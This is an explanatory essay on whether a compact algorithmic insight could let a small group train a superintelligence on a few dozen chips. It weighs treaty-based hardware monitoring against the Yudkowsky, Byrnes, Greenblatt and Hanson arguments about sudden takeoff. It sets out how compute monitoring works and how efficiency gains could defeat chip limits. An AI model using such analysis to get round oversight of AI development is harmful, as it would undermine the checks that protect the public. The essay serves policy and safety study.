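# Whether algorithmic insight alone could let a small group build a rival superintelligence

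## What hardware monitoring watches, and how large a saving would defeat it

Most plans for keeping anyone from building a superintelligence without permission rely on the large amount of computing hardware needed to train advanced AI. A superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. As long as building one takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, inspectors have something large to look for. The plans fail if somebody discovers a training method that needs only a few dozen chips. How likely is such a discovery, and could a small group make it and use it? A small group here means a team without the money and chips of a large company or a state, which could run at most a few dozen advanced AI chips without being noticed.

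The worry predates today's language models. In 2012 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel asked whether humanity should build a global "AI Nanny", a machine somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance, that would hold back more powerful AI and other dangerous technology until people understood them better. The Nanny would hand over control after a fixed term. The philosopher Nick Bostrom addressed the problem more generally in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, and argued that if the urn holds even one technology that lets a few people easily wreck civilisation, only much stronger preventive policing and global governance would protect a world that keeps inventing.

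More recent proposals replace the guardian AI with a treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted one in which the United States and China lead a coalition that caps the size of training runs, restricts some AI research and tracks AI chips worldwide. They believe it would work technically if states adopted it now, but concede that the political will is missing. Both a guardian AI and a treaty body would need to learn of a rival project before it succeeded. The usual answer is hardware-based monitoring, which detects or limits AI development by tracking chips, data centres and the size of training runs.

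### Training compute and the two kinds of "secret sauce"

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure for combining them with a piece of text to guess what comes next. Training adjusts the parameters. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, divides training into two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict raw text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant. Running the finished model does not change its parameters. Researchers call the operations used to run the model inference compute, and the total number of operations used to make it training compute.

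The unit for both is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. For pretraining a simple approximation works well:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or piece of a word in the training text. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took 6 × 1.75×10^11 × 3×10^11, or roughly 3×10^23 FLOP. A small group's yearly computing budget is close to that figure.

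An efficiency gain is the factor by which a better method reduces the training compute needed to reach the same capability. With an efficiency gain of 10, a developer could reproduce GPT-3's abilities with 3×10^22 FLOP instead of 3×10^23.

People who argue about such methods often talk about a "secret sauce", but the meaning of the phrase has changed. In older debates it meant a compact insight, a short, statable idea that would by itself unlock most of general intelligence. Around today's AI companies it more often means a proprietary technique, which is any method that one developer knows and the others don't. A company can own dozens of proprietary techniques, some of them worth a factor of two, without having a compact insight, so the fact that it guards a valuable technique is no evidence that such an insight exists. A compact insight also wouldn't have to be secret, since its discoverer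 might publish it.

### Why monitors count chips

Chips are easier to monitor than training methods, which can be sent by email, because chips have to be manufactured, shipped, powered and cooled, and inspectors can count them at each step. Scher and colleagues argue that verification is feasible because AI chips are expensive and specialised, frontier development takes thousands of them, and only a few companies control the supply chain. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML supplies. With the cooperation of both companies, a coalition could know about nearly every new chip from the day it left the factory. Chips that companies have already bought are harder to account for, so Scher and colleagues would combine supply-chain records and mandatory reporting with power monitoring, intelligence work and whistleblowers.

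Frontier AI companies, those training the most capable models at a given time, use hardware that is hard to hide. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called GPT-6 Astra the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, the type of chip that does most AI training. Analysts compare such clusters by converting their computing power into equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip introduced in 2022. The largest data centre in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from a nonprofit institute that tracks AI computing, is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Sites of this class draw close to a gigawatt of electrical power, roughly as much as a million American homes.

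Ownership is also concentrated. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Since 2022, 72% of the global total has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

Chip counts can miss smuggled hardware. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia. Scher and colleagues price sixteen H100s at about $500,000, or some $31,000 each. At that price, $3 billion buys nearly 100,000 of them, though the comparison is rough because the shipments may have consisted of newer chips or whole servers. Still, the case shows that a determined buyer with a large market behind it can get around controls that rest on export rules alone.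 A worldwide agreement would provide more means of enforcement, including access to the buyer's own country. A small group would also have no such market behind it, and would be trying to hide a roomful of equipment.

Scher and colleagues would let anyone hold up to sixteen H100 chips outside monitored facilities. That many chips fit into two servers that together draw about 20 kilowatts. This section uses "unmonitored limit" to mean the most computing hardware that a monitoring scheme lets anyone hold without inspection. Every scheme needs such a limit because universities, hospitals and small firms also own AI chips, and inspecting them all would be unpopular and slow. The limit is safe only if nobody can do anything catastrophic with the hardware it allows.

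### What the law covers in late 2026

No monitoring scheme of this kind is in force. Governments have instead enacted a few training-compute thresholds above which developers take on extra duties. The best known, described in Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), is in the European Union's AI Act. The act classifies a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, and the model's provider has had to meet additional requirements since August 2025. In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework, a federal rule, used the same number, but the Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes the White House accord of September 2026 as a voluntary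 promise by six companies to adopt internal controls and outside audits, with no new regulatory requirements.

These thresholds identify large developers for scrutiny, but they don't limit the size of a training run or require anyone to count chips. Even finding out which models exceed them can be difficult. When Epoch AI compiled a list of models above 10^25 FLOP, several developers had published too little for a direct estimate, so its researchers searched public leaderboards for models that scored as well as ones known to be above that level. Kumar and Manning estimated that about 30 publicly available models exceeded the European threshold in April 2025, including two above 10^26 FLOP. They forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028.

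That forecast assumes that capable models keep getting bigger. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in early December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. The thresholds may therefore not track capability closely, and some of the most capable systems in the world may fall below the 10^26 line that California and New York chose to identify them. Anthropic has argued since June for lowering it to 10^25.

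### The central sum

How much could a group do while staying under the unmonitored limit? Start with one H100. At the 16-bit precision common in training it performs about 10^15 FLOP per second at full speed. It never runs at full speed for long, because chips wait for data and for one another, and 40% is a reasonable figure for a competent team. That leaves 4×10^14 useful operations per second, or 6.4×10^15 for sixteen chips. A year has about 3.15×10^7 seconds. So:

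16 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15×10^7 ≈ 2×10^23 FLOP per year

This is about two thirds of what GPT-3 took.

The largest known training run is that of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it took about 5×10^26 FLOP, roughly 2,500 times the 2×10^23 FLOP in the other half of the comparison. The evidence for this estimate is limited, because Epoch AI relied largely on xAI's public statements, which it warns are often vague.

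Bhatia (2026), in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale*, an Italian edition of a New York Times article, gives a newer and larger figure of nearly 10^27 operations for GPT-6 Astra, which would double the gap to about 5,000. That figure is at least consistent with the hardware. A chip of Nvidia's Blackwell generation performs about 2.5×10^15 FLOP per second, so 100,000 of them at 40% use would perform 10^20 per second and reach 10^27 in a little under four months, an ordinary length for a big run.

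The table sets some well-known models against the sixteen chips. The figures for the GPT series are Bhatia's.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 (2018) | 1.8×10^19 | 47 minutes |
| GPT-2 (2019) | 5×10^21 | 9 days |
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | 2.6×10^24 | 13 years |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1×10^25 | about 100 years |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | under 10^26 | under 500 years |
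| Grok 4 (2025) | 5×10^26 | about 2,500 years |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | nearly 10^27 | nearly 5,000 years |

The number of years in the last column is also the efficiency gain a group would need to finish the same job in one year. The gain would have to be 100-fold for GPT-4 and 2,500-fold for Grok 4.

The largest run is the conventional baseline, but it shows how much compute the biggest user used. The Claude row is arguably closer to how much compute frontier capability takes when a developer is good at training. If so, the gap is below 500, perhaps well below. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) sees the disclosure as bad news for agreements that depend on verifying compute, and notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning. But Vladimir Nesov replied there that "most" models is compatible with the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, having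 used more than 10^26. Anthropic's low figure also depends on its proprietary techniques, so an outside group that doesn't know them has to make up the difference before it can claim any saving of its own.

A central value of 2,500 still seems fair, with a range from a few hundred to 5,000. Experts who follow this closely can't estimate the gap in computing between a pair of servers and the frontier to within a factor of ten.

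### What the sum leaves out

The most important omission is how much training compute a superintelligence would take, which nobody knows. The sum measures the distance to existing models, and none of the models in the table is far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. If today's methods would need a run ten times the size of GPT-6 Astra's to get there, the gap is a factor of 50,000. If they would not get there at any size, the gap can't be calculated this way, and everything depends on the new method. Epoch AI also estimates that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so the gap would keep growing for a group that wanted to match whatever companies had built by the time it finished, unless a working treaty stopped that growth.

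The estimate also leaves out other factors that would help the group. It could train for three years instead of one on the same chips, which would cut the gap from 2,500 to about 830. An H100 does 8-bit arithmetic roughly twice as fast as 16-bit, so if the group could train at 8-bit precision throughout, the gap would fall to about 400. If it also broke the limit and used 160 chips instead of sixteen, at a cost of some $5 million, the gap would fall to around 40. Each of these steps is plausible alone, but combining them requires a patient, skilled and well-funded group that nobody notices for three years, which is a lot to assume. Even then, the group would need a fortyfold saving just to equal a model from 2025.

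The group could also start from an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone may download and run. Scher and colleagues list two, DeepSeek-R1, trained with about 4×10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, trained with about 5×10^24. Sixteen H100s would need twenty to twenty-five years to do that much training, but the group can download either model for free, and no inspector can take back the copies. How much this helps depends on the discovery. A better way of doing reinforcement learning could build directly on an existing model. A new kind of architecture would usually have to be trained from random parameters, so an existing model would help much less, though the group could still use it to write code or produce training text.

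Finding the method also takes compute. Estimates of training compute normally cover only the final run, as Epoch AI points out in explaining why GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5. Counting the earlier experiments, GPT-5 probably used more in total. According to 机器之心, Kaplan makes a similar point about Anthropic. He says compute remains perhaps the most important resource in AI research even when single runs stay small, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. A group with sixteen chips would have to fit its failed experiments into the same 2×10^23 FLOP a year. If experiments took nine tenths of that, as is common in research, the gap for the final run would be ten times wider.

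Sixteen H100 chips are also short of memory. Each has 80 gigabytes, for a total of 1.28 terabytes, and standard training methods keep about 16 bytes in memory for every parameter. The group could therefore train a model of at most about 80 billion parameters, less than half the size of GPT-3, unless it moved data in and out of slower storage and accepted the delay. So the new method would have to work with a fairly small model as well as a short training run. The group would then have to run the finished model on the same two servers, while a large company runs its models on hundreds of thousands of chips.

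In 18 days, sixteen chips pass 10^22 FLOP, the level above which Scher and colleagues would require approval for a training run. They need five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, where the same proposal bans training outright, and fifty years to reach the threshold in European law. A group with a 2,500-fold saving would finish its run in about a year at 2×10^23 FLOP, one-fiftieth of the European threshold. Without approval, it would be violating the proposed treaty for most of that year, but the treaty's limits could be enforced only if somebody was monitoring the group's chips.

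People disagree about whether a saving of that size is possible. Some think general intelligence rests on a compact insight nobody has had yet, so whoever finds it could close the whole gap at once, and chip monitoring would give no warning. Others think capability comes from scale and many small improvements, most of which researchers found by using large amounts of hardware, and some of which help only in large training runs. If they are right, a small team with one good idea would still need hundreds or thousands of times more computing power than it could use unmonitored. A third view is that the gap will close without a breakthrough, because training methods improve every year while the treaty's limit on unmonitored chips stays fixed, until sixteen chips can do what now takes a hundred thousand.

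## The view that one compact insight would be enough

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog about whether one AI project could suddenly overtake the rest of the world, which they called "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. Hanson's test case was Doug Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968 and planned to use its own tools to build better ones. If any small team should have pulled away from everyone else, it was this one, but it lost most of its funding a few years later. Hanson concluded that tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones.

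Yudkowsky answered that a takeover of this kind had happened before, when human brains appeared. He attributed the difference between Engelbart's team and a self-improving AI largely to feedback. Engelbart's tools helped his team share documents but didn't change the brains doing the inventing, whereas an AI that rewrites its own methods gets better at making further improvements.

Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008), one of his posts in the debate, compares self-improvement to a bond. If the owner spends the interest, the gains grow in a straight line, y = mt. If the interest buys more bonds, growth depends on the total so far, dy/dt = my, and the total grows exponentially, y = e^(mt). Yudkowsky thought a self-improving AI would either stall, because each improvement yielded too little to produce the next, or run away. He thought progress at a pace people could follow would take an unlikely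 coincidence. A commenter correctly objected that the equation allows any value of m, so capability could double every year, if m is 0.7 per year, or every day, if m is about 250.

So the argument needs other evidence that the step to general intelligence is small and that the hardware for it already exists. Yudkowsky based the first claim on a comparison of people with chimpanzees. He also thought hardware was so far ahead of AI theory that getting the theory right could produce "a huge, discontinuous jolt". He suspected that a mid-sized computer cluster would be enough for an AI to think much faster than a person.

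Yudkowsky later gave lower figures, which Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, quotes in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). Yudkowsky said a superintelligence could probably run a human-level mind on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He said humans might at best get artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, to run on a home computer from 1995, and that getting close to that might take a hundred years or a thousand. *Is it possible to prevent AGI*, a LessWrong post, gives the 1995 figure without the timescale and argues that computers capable of running AGI may already be everywhere.

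Byrnes doubts that a 286 would be enough, because he thinks the 16 megabytes of memory it can address are too little to hold what a person knows. But the compact-insight view doesn't depend on a machine that limited. Sixteen H100s perform roughly a hundred million times as many operations per second as a 1995 home computer. If Yudkowsky is even roughly right about the minimum computing power needed, a small group's system could require a million times more and still run on those sixteen chips, though they might not be enough to train it.

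In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose making it illegal to hold more than eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring, half the number Scher and colleagues would allow. They set the limit low because nobody knows where the danger begins. They would also ban publishing research on more efficient AI methods, which only makes sense if better methods could make any fixed limit on chips ineffective, though they don't claim that one idea would be enough.

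### Byrnes's "brain in a box"

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) gives the fullest recent version of the view. Byrnes thinks language models will never become superintelligent. He expects a different kind of AI to do so, one that learns roughly as the brain does, and he guesses it will arrive in 5 to 25 years. He calls the compact insight a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and he thinks today's developers are making up for its absence with enormous amounts of hardware and labour.

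Byrnes says, for example, that nobody will need to do research to invent good robot-control software. An economist might say that people must do that research, and an enthusiast for language models might say that AIs will do it. But a person can sit down at the controls of an unfamiliar robot without any prior research project, because an ordinary brain works out the controls in a few hours. Eight billion copies of essentially one brain design do every job in the economy, and Byrnes expects one AI design to do the same.

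Put together from Yudkowsky and Byrnes, the argument runs:

1. Evolution produced the brain's learning method, and a small genome holds the instructions for it.
2. Human and ape brains differ little, so a few changes were enough to get from ape abilities to human ones.
3. One learning method, repeated across the cortex (the folded outer layer of the brain), learns vision, language, movement and mathematics.
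4. So a short description of general learning exists, and researchers could find it.
5. An AI using that method would need very little training compute.
6. Once the method did anything impressive, it would take little more work to reach superintelligence.

The last two steps are the threat to chip monitoring. Byrnes guesses that one gaming GPU could train a human-level AI from scratch, and he speaks of using 1,000 times less training compute than developers were using in 2022. He takes GPT-4's 2×10^25 FLOP as the baseline, so the reduced requirement would be 2×10^22 FLOP. Sixteen H100s would finish that in about five weeks. A single gaming card would need most of a decade, so his two estimates agree only if the true requirement is lower still. Either way, he expects that once the method was known, tens of thousands of groups could train a superintelligence, and knowing where all the giant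 data centres are would help governments only a little. He doesn't defend the compute estimate in that post. It depends on how much computing a brain does, which is a separate dispute.

### What fits in a genome

The human genome has about three billion letters. Each is one of four possible letters and so carries two bits, for a total of 6×10^9 bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has around 10^14 synapses, the connections between nerve cells. That is less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per synapse, so the genome can't contain a wiring diagram, only rules for growing a brain and letting it learn. Most of the genome has nothing to do with brains, and a commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* put the part that codes for the brain at about one megabyte, the length of a long novel.

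This is hard to fault as an upper limit, but a genome depends on biological machinery outside itself. An egg cell reads it, a womb supplies the conditions for development, and a body with eyes and hands sends signals to the growing brain from before birth. An AI on a chip can do without the parts of that machinery that only build tissue, but other parts may shape what the brain learns, and nobody knows how much.

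The genome also leaves out everything a person learns. A newborn can do no useful work, and takes some twenty years of experience, much of it with teachers, to become an engineer. Farming and rocketry took many generations of people building on what others had written down or shown them. So even a short learning method can still need a lot of experience to produce a capable mind. A small group could partly make up for this by giving its AI most of what humanity has written, but practical experience is harder to get. Byrnes compares his future AI to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that mastered Go and chess by playing against itself, but another commenter pointed out that games offer unlimited practice, a clear score and no penalty for failed experiments, conditions that few other fields offer.

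Byrnes mostly rejects the view that the genome resembles the product of a training run over millions of lifetimes, full of intricate settings that programmers would struggle to reproduce. He accepts that evolution did some fine-tuning of the rules, in settings such as learning rates and which regions connect to which, but thinks a small team could get these right by trial and error, a claim no one can check until the method exists.

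### Apes and people

In his version of the ape argument, Yudkowsky noted that chimpanzees share about 95% of human DNA but have no science or industry. He took this to suggest a threshold, where a mind may gain little from each new part until the last one is in place, and then gain a great deal at once. He said the comparison only lightly suggests this, because humans and chimpanzees diverged long enough ago for many evolutionary changes to have occurred since.

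A five per cent difference across three billion letters is 150 million letters, or nearly 40 megabytes, which is plenty of room for many separate inventions. Most of those differences surely have nothing to do with thinking, but we can't conclude from the total that the relevant ones were few.

A larger difficulty is that the human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. If people are cleverer mainly because they have more of the same tissue, the comparison supports the view that capability comes from scale. In a 2013 report, which *New report: Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* summarises, Yudkowsky reasoned that because brains use a lot of energy, our ancestors' brains would have kept growing only if extra tissue was becoming more valuable, presumably because the wiring had improved. That is plausible, but it means that wiring and size both mattered, and it leaves open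 how much each contributed. Language is a third possible explanation. A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* suggested that it was the last part needed, since chimpanzees can form simple concepts but have no words to combine them with.

Sceptics of a sudden jump still need to explain why humans are so far ahead of other animals. In the comments on *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2*, one reader complained that the usual arguments against such a jump prove too much. If progress in intelligence is always smooth and brains are already close to efficient, humans should never have left other animals so far behind. A separate comment there forecast a roughly hundredfold improvement over 6 to 12 months, which is far milder than the fastest foom stories.

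### One method for many skills

Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex. It consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with around six layers of cells, and he regards it as more or less one learning method that starts out random and learns whatever patterns its inputs contain. This fits observations of people born blind, in whom parts of the cortex that normally handle vision handle touch and language instead.

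But other parts of the brain learn too. Readers of *Foom & Doom 1* pointed out that learning to blink at a warning tone depends on the cerebellum, and learning to fear something depends on the amygdala. One reader who had built models of the basal ganglia, which help to select actions, thought that the cortex does much the same job as a language model and that AI lacks everything beneath the cortex. On that view, the missing piece would add to existing models rather than replace them, and it might not make them cheap to train.

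Another reader went further and argued that researchers have already found the simple core. The transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, takes a few pages to describe. Several quite different designs now match it without clearly beating it, which suggests that they share a bottleneck and that most further gains come from scale. If so, the compact insight was found in 2017, but using it to full effect requires a data centre. Someone replied in the same thread that the bottleneck may belong to the whole approach of training on text, so a different approach might avoid it. Byrnes's own answer draws on neuroscience. He says that there are dozens of theories of what the layers of the cortex do, but that existing simulations are very limited, whereas a correct and complete theory could be turned into a program that founds companies and invents new sciences.

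### From a short description to a discovery

A learning method can be short and still hard to find, just as somebody who doesn't know a six-digit code may need a million tries to open the lock. Even if the brain's learning rules fit into one megabyte, there are 2^8,000,000 possible files of that length, and researchers can find the right one only if theory or experiments narrow the search.

Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of great commercial value that someone could have made years earlier are rare, though he gives a few examples, including Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproved since 1859 despite a $1 million prize, to show that a problem can have an elegant solution and still stay open for a long time. AI proved it in November 2026. This supports his general point that old problems can be solved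 suddenly, but it isn't an example of a few people succeeding with a gaming computer and a new theory of the brain.

Evolution did find the method, but through a search that nobody could repeat. *On AI and Compute*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares several milestones for the computing needed to reach human-level AI. Only one, re-running the brain's evolution, remains out of reach under the fast growth in training compute that the post assumes. People should need far less computing than evolution did, since evolution tries changes blindly and wasn't directed at producing scientists. They can also study a working brain, but neuroscientists have been doing that for decades, with billions of dollars, and by Byrnes's own account they haven't succeeded.

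A learner with a short description may also need a lot of compute to train. *Thoughts on hardware limits to prevent AGI* estimates that 64 kilobytes of machine code could hold a program that trains and runs a transformer, and still have room for a simple physics simulation, but the program would get near AGI only on a large and fast enough computer. So even if the genome argument is entirely right, it gives no reason to expect that a general learner would fit under the unmonitored limit. Support for that expectation has to come from the brain's modest use of energy and operations.

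### The efficiency ceiling and the sudden jump

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes explains why he doesn't expect the new method to start out clumsy and inefficient, as most inventions do. He describes two schools of thought about machine learning. The first, which he generally agrees with and loosely associates with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, holds that people who try something new soon come close to the most efficient way of doing it with the hardware and data they have. Christiano suggested in 2018 that twenty good graduate students from 1990, given the computers, software and data of 2017, could nearly match the state of the art in three years. The second school expects a long list of improvements that take thousands of person-years to find and together improve efficiency by factors of hundreds or thousands.

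Suppose a new method could, at its best, train a superintelligence on ten H100s. If the first working version wasted a factor of 10,000, it would need 100,000 chips, and only a frontier company could run it. Inspectors would see the data centre, and the public would see an expensive, mediocre product improve over several years. But if researchers removed most of the waste in a few months, while the method was still a curiosity being tested on small problems, it would skip the expensive stage and already be cheap by the time it did anything important.

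Byrnes thinks two features of brain-like AI would make the jump sharper than any in the history of language models. Its abilities wouldn't depend on training data, so developers couldn't spend years improving it by collecting better data. Each training run would also take so little computing that researchers could test ideas much faster.

Byrnes's evidence is weaker than his reasoning. He estimates that, apart from the transformer, changes to the core learning method of language models have improved efficiency by less than a factor of ten since 2018. But his estimate was a factor of three to five before commenters objected, and he says he has no experience training such models. Image recognition seems to be evidence against his view. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, in his conversation with Yudkowsky, cited an OpenAI analysis that found a 44-fold efficiency gain over seven years, which is a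 slow approach to any ceiling. Byrnes says such analogies are weak evidence in either direction.

Christiano, the best-known advocate of gradual progress, can also use the ceiling claim to argue that people quickly take whatever gains are available, leaving nothing large for a small group to find. To argue for a sudden jump, Byrnes has to add that a much better approach exists and that everyone has so far missed it. He does believe this, because of the cortex. He can then use the ceiling claim to estimate how fast progress would be after the discovery, but not whether anyone will make it.

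### Greenblatt's objection and Byrnes's reply

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote the most detailed reply to *Foom & Doom 1*. He argued that someone will have a worse version of the method before anyone has the complete one. Developers could make that version useful early by combining it with language models or running it on enormous clusters. He therefore expects that more than a year before a gaming GPU can train a superintelligence, someone will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. He also doesn't accept that a simple core means quick development. Modern language models took years to develop, even though a 30-page guide could explain their core.

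Greenblatt also used AlphaZero to argue against Byrnes. He measures progress in standard deviations of skill among human players. A skilled player might be two standard deviations above the middle, and a strongly superhuman program about 7.5. He estimates that AlphaZero gained two to four standard deviations for every tenfold increase in compute, so it needed some 30 to 300 times more compute to go from skilled to strongly superhuman. He expects AI in general to gain about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase at the point where systems match top humans. At that rate, the same improvement would take nearly 40,000 times more compute.

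These numbers matter more to a small group than to a company, which could rent more hardware. A group that could only just reach skilled-human level with a year on sixteen H100s would need at least thirty years on the same chips to get well past the best humans, unless it kept finding better methods.

Another commenter argued from evolution, which can only keep changes that help at the time. If the brain's method has, say, twenty parts, each must have been useful when it appeared, so an AI with five of them should already be somewhat impressive. A further reply pointed out that researchers who copy the brain needn't follow the order in which evolution built it. It compared them to someone who takes apart a modern steam engine and copies the pieces one by one. Engineers developed the engine through a series of cruder machines that all worked, but the copy may do nothing until the last piece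 is in.

Byrnes answered that his critics were counting from the wrong point. He claims only that little work, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years, separates the first impressive results from superintelligence. Years of effort may come before that, but an AI with only five of twenty necessary parts would do nothing that language models can't already do, so hardly anyone would care. He doubts that developers could add the parts to language models, since he thinks the cortex is the crucial one and AI companies already use the others where they help. He also suspects that combining the new method with imitation of human text would hinder it. He compares language models to the older Go programs, which played well, and the future AI he expects to AlphaGo and its successors, which overtook them. Greenblatt pointed out that this comparison implies language models will take over a large share of human work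 first, which would make the world very different from one where a basement project surprises everybody.

Byrnes's starting point also shifts as language models improve, because a rival method must do more before anyone finds it impressive, which leaves less distance to superintelligence. His claim that the final stretch is short therefore becomes easier to satisfy every year, partly because of progress in language models, which is unrelated to how brains work.

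Greenblatt gave about 3% to the full scenario, in which a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks. That estimate assumes that no larger group has built powerful AI first, and it excludes worlds where governments are holding other developers back, as they would under a treaty. A treaty would also have to last for decades, which gives a small group more time, and a group that took two years instead of two weeks would still defeat it. The chance that matters for whether monitoring would work under a treaty could therefore well be higher than 3%, though Greenblatt's reasons for doubting that a first success would need so little computing power would still apply.

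### What would show beforehand, and what language models count for

If Byrnes is right, outsiders would have little evidence that superintelligence was close. He expects the decisive work to look like an obscure branch of AI research, with toy models, public papers and a few enthusiasts, until two years or less before superintelligence. Because training would be cheap, the developers wouldn't need revenue or investors, and they might never release a product. Their chip counts and electricity bills would look normal. The best early sign would probably come from neuroscience or small-scale experiments, such as a theory of the cortex that starts to work beyond toy problems, or a system that invents a grammatical language without ever having read one, much as deaf children in Nicaragua created their own sign language.

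The view's bolder prediction is that language models will stall. Byrnes's test of real AGI is whether an AI can found a company and bring it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help, and he thinks language models will never pass. He also wrote that learning by imitation has a natural ceiling at existing human knowledge. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is hard to reconcile with that ceiling, because nobody had written down a proof to imitate. He could reply that a computer can check its own answers in mathematics, as it can in Go, but not in running a company.

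Yudkowsky has been fairly open about how little his view predicted. In a discussion with Ngo, he called the success of OpenAI's GPT models some evidence for the view of Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, who had made something like an advance prediction of it. Asked what capabilities he had expected to see before AGI, Yudkowsky could recall no particular predictions from 2008 to 2015, and said his model of the future didn't require any. He remained unconvinced that a GPT with 3×10^14 parameters, trained on 10^13 samples, would match a human. If a sample is a token, that training run would take about 2×10^28 FLOP, about twenty times as much as GPT-6 Astra. Nobody has tried it, but much smaller models have gone further than he seemed to expect.

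Greenblatt argued in 2025 that the sudden view implied nothing in particular about the period before AGI, so what people had seen couldn't count in its favour. The gradual view implied enormous investment in AI before AGI, and he thought the investment should shift the odds about two to one towards that view. Someone who had given the sudden view an even chance would drop to one in three, while someone who had been 90% sure of it would still be 82% sure. The commercial and mathematical results since then justify a larger shift.

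That shift is mostly about which method gets to superintelligence first. Language models show that very capable AI can be built without a theory of the brain, but their success doesn't rule out a method that needs a thousandth of the compute. The best evidence that such a method exists is still the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts and learns without reading trillions of words. If a treaty stopped the largest training runs, researchers could keep looking for that method unless the treaty also restricted research.

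## The view that capability comes from scale and many small improvements

Robin Hanson doubts that any single method could improve every part of a mind. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, he says intelligence comes from having many tools, none of them fully general. Most of the value of ordinary tools lies in the specific ones, and he expects the same of mental tools. If he is right, there is no such method for a small team to find.

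Hanson has made the same point about cities, in a post that he and Yudkowsky reprinted. By one estimate, the land in and around New York was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002, mostly because of how its people are organised, which nobody fully understands. Yet nobody worries that a theorist will discover the mathematics of cities, design a perfect one and take over the world economy. Cities work because people have got many details right, and Hanson expects minds to improve just as gradually.

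Hanson summed up his reasons in *Debating Yudkowsky* after the two held a live debate in 2011. Economists who study innovation find that most of its value comes from many small improvements. Widely useful innovations are rarer and usually need a lot of small ones to support them. An insight that improved thinking in general would be about as widely useful as an innovation can be, so it should be among the rarest. He added that most successes in AI had come when hardware got cheap enough to run old methods with more computing power. He thinks people pulled ahead of chimpanzees through culture, which gives little benefit until there is enough of it and then a great deal. That would produce the same sudden gap without any large change in the brain.

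Hanson also sided with Doug Lenat, who wrote Eurisko, a self-improving 1980s program that Yudkowsky admired. Lenat concluded from it that AI systems learn slowly because they know so little, and he started Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand. Yudkowsky thought nearly all of Cyc's knowledge was fake, since little would be left if someone replaced its English labels with random symbols. Language models have since settled much of this dispute. Knowledge turned out to matter a great deal, as Hanson said, but the models learned it from text with one general method, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view that intelligence is the ability to learn things. In *Foom Update* (2022), Hanson allowed that recent systems suggest that architecture, meaning a system's overall design, has a substantial influence, though not obviously more than in earlier AI.

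Hanson's case is broad, but the evidence for individual points is often thin. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reprints a passage in which Hanson makes fifteen points in one paragraph. A reader complained that the works Hanson cites don't support such strong statements. Muehlhauser agreed, though he considers Hanson one of the best-informed critics of a sudden takeoff.

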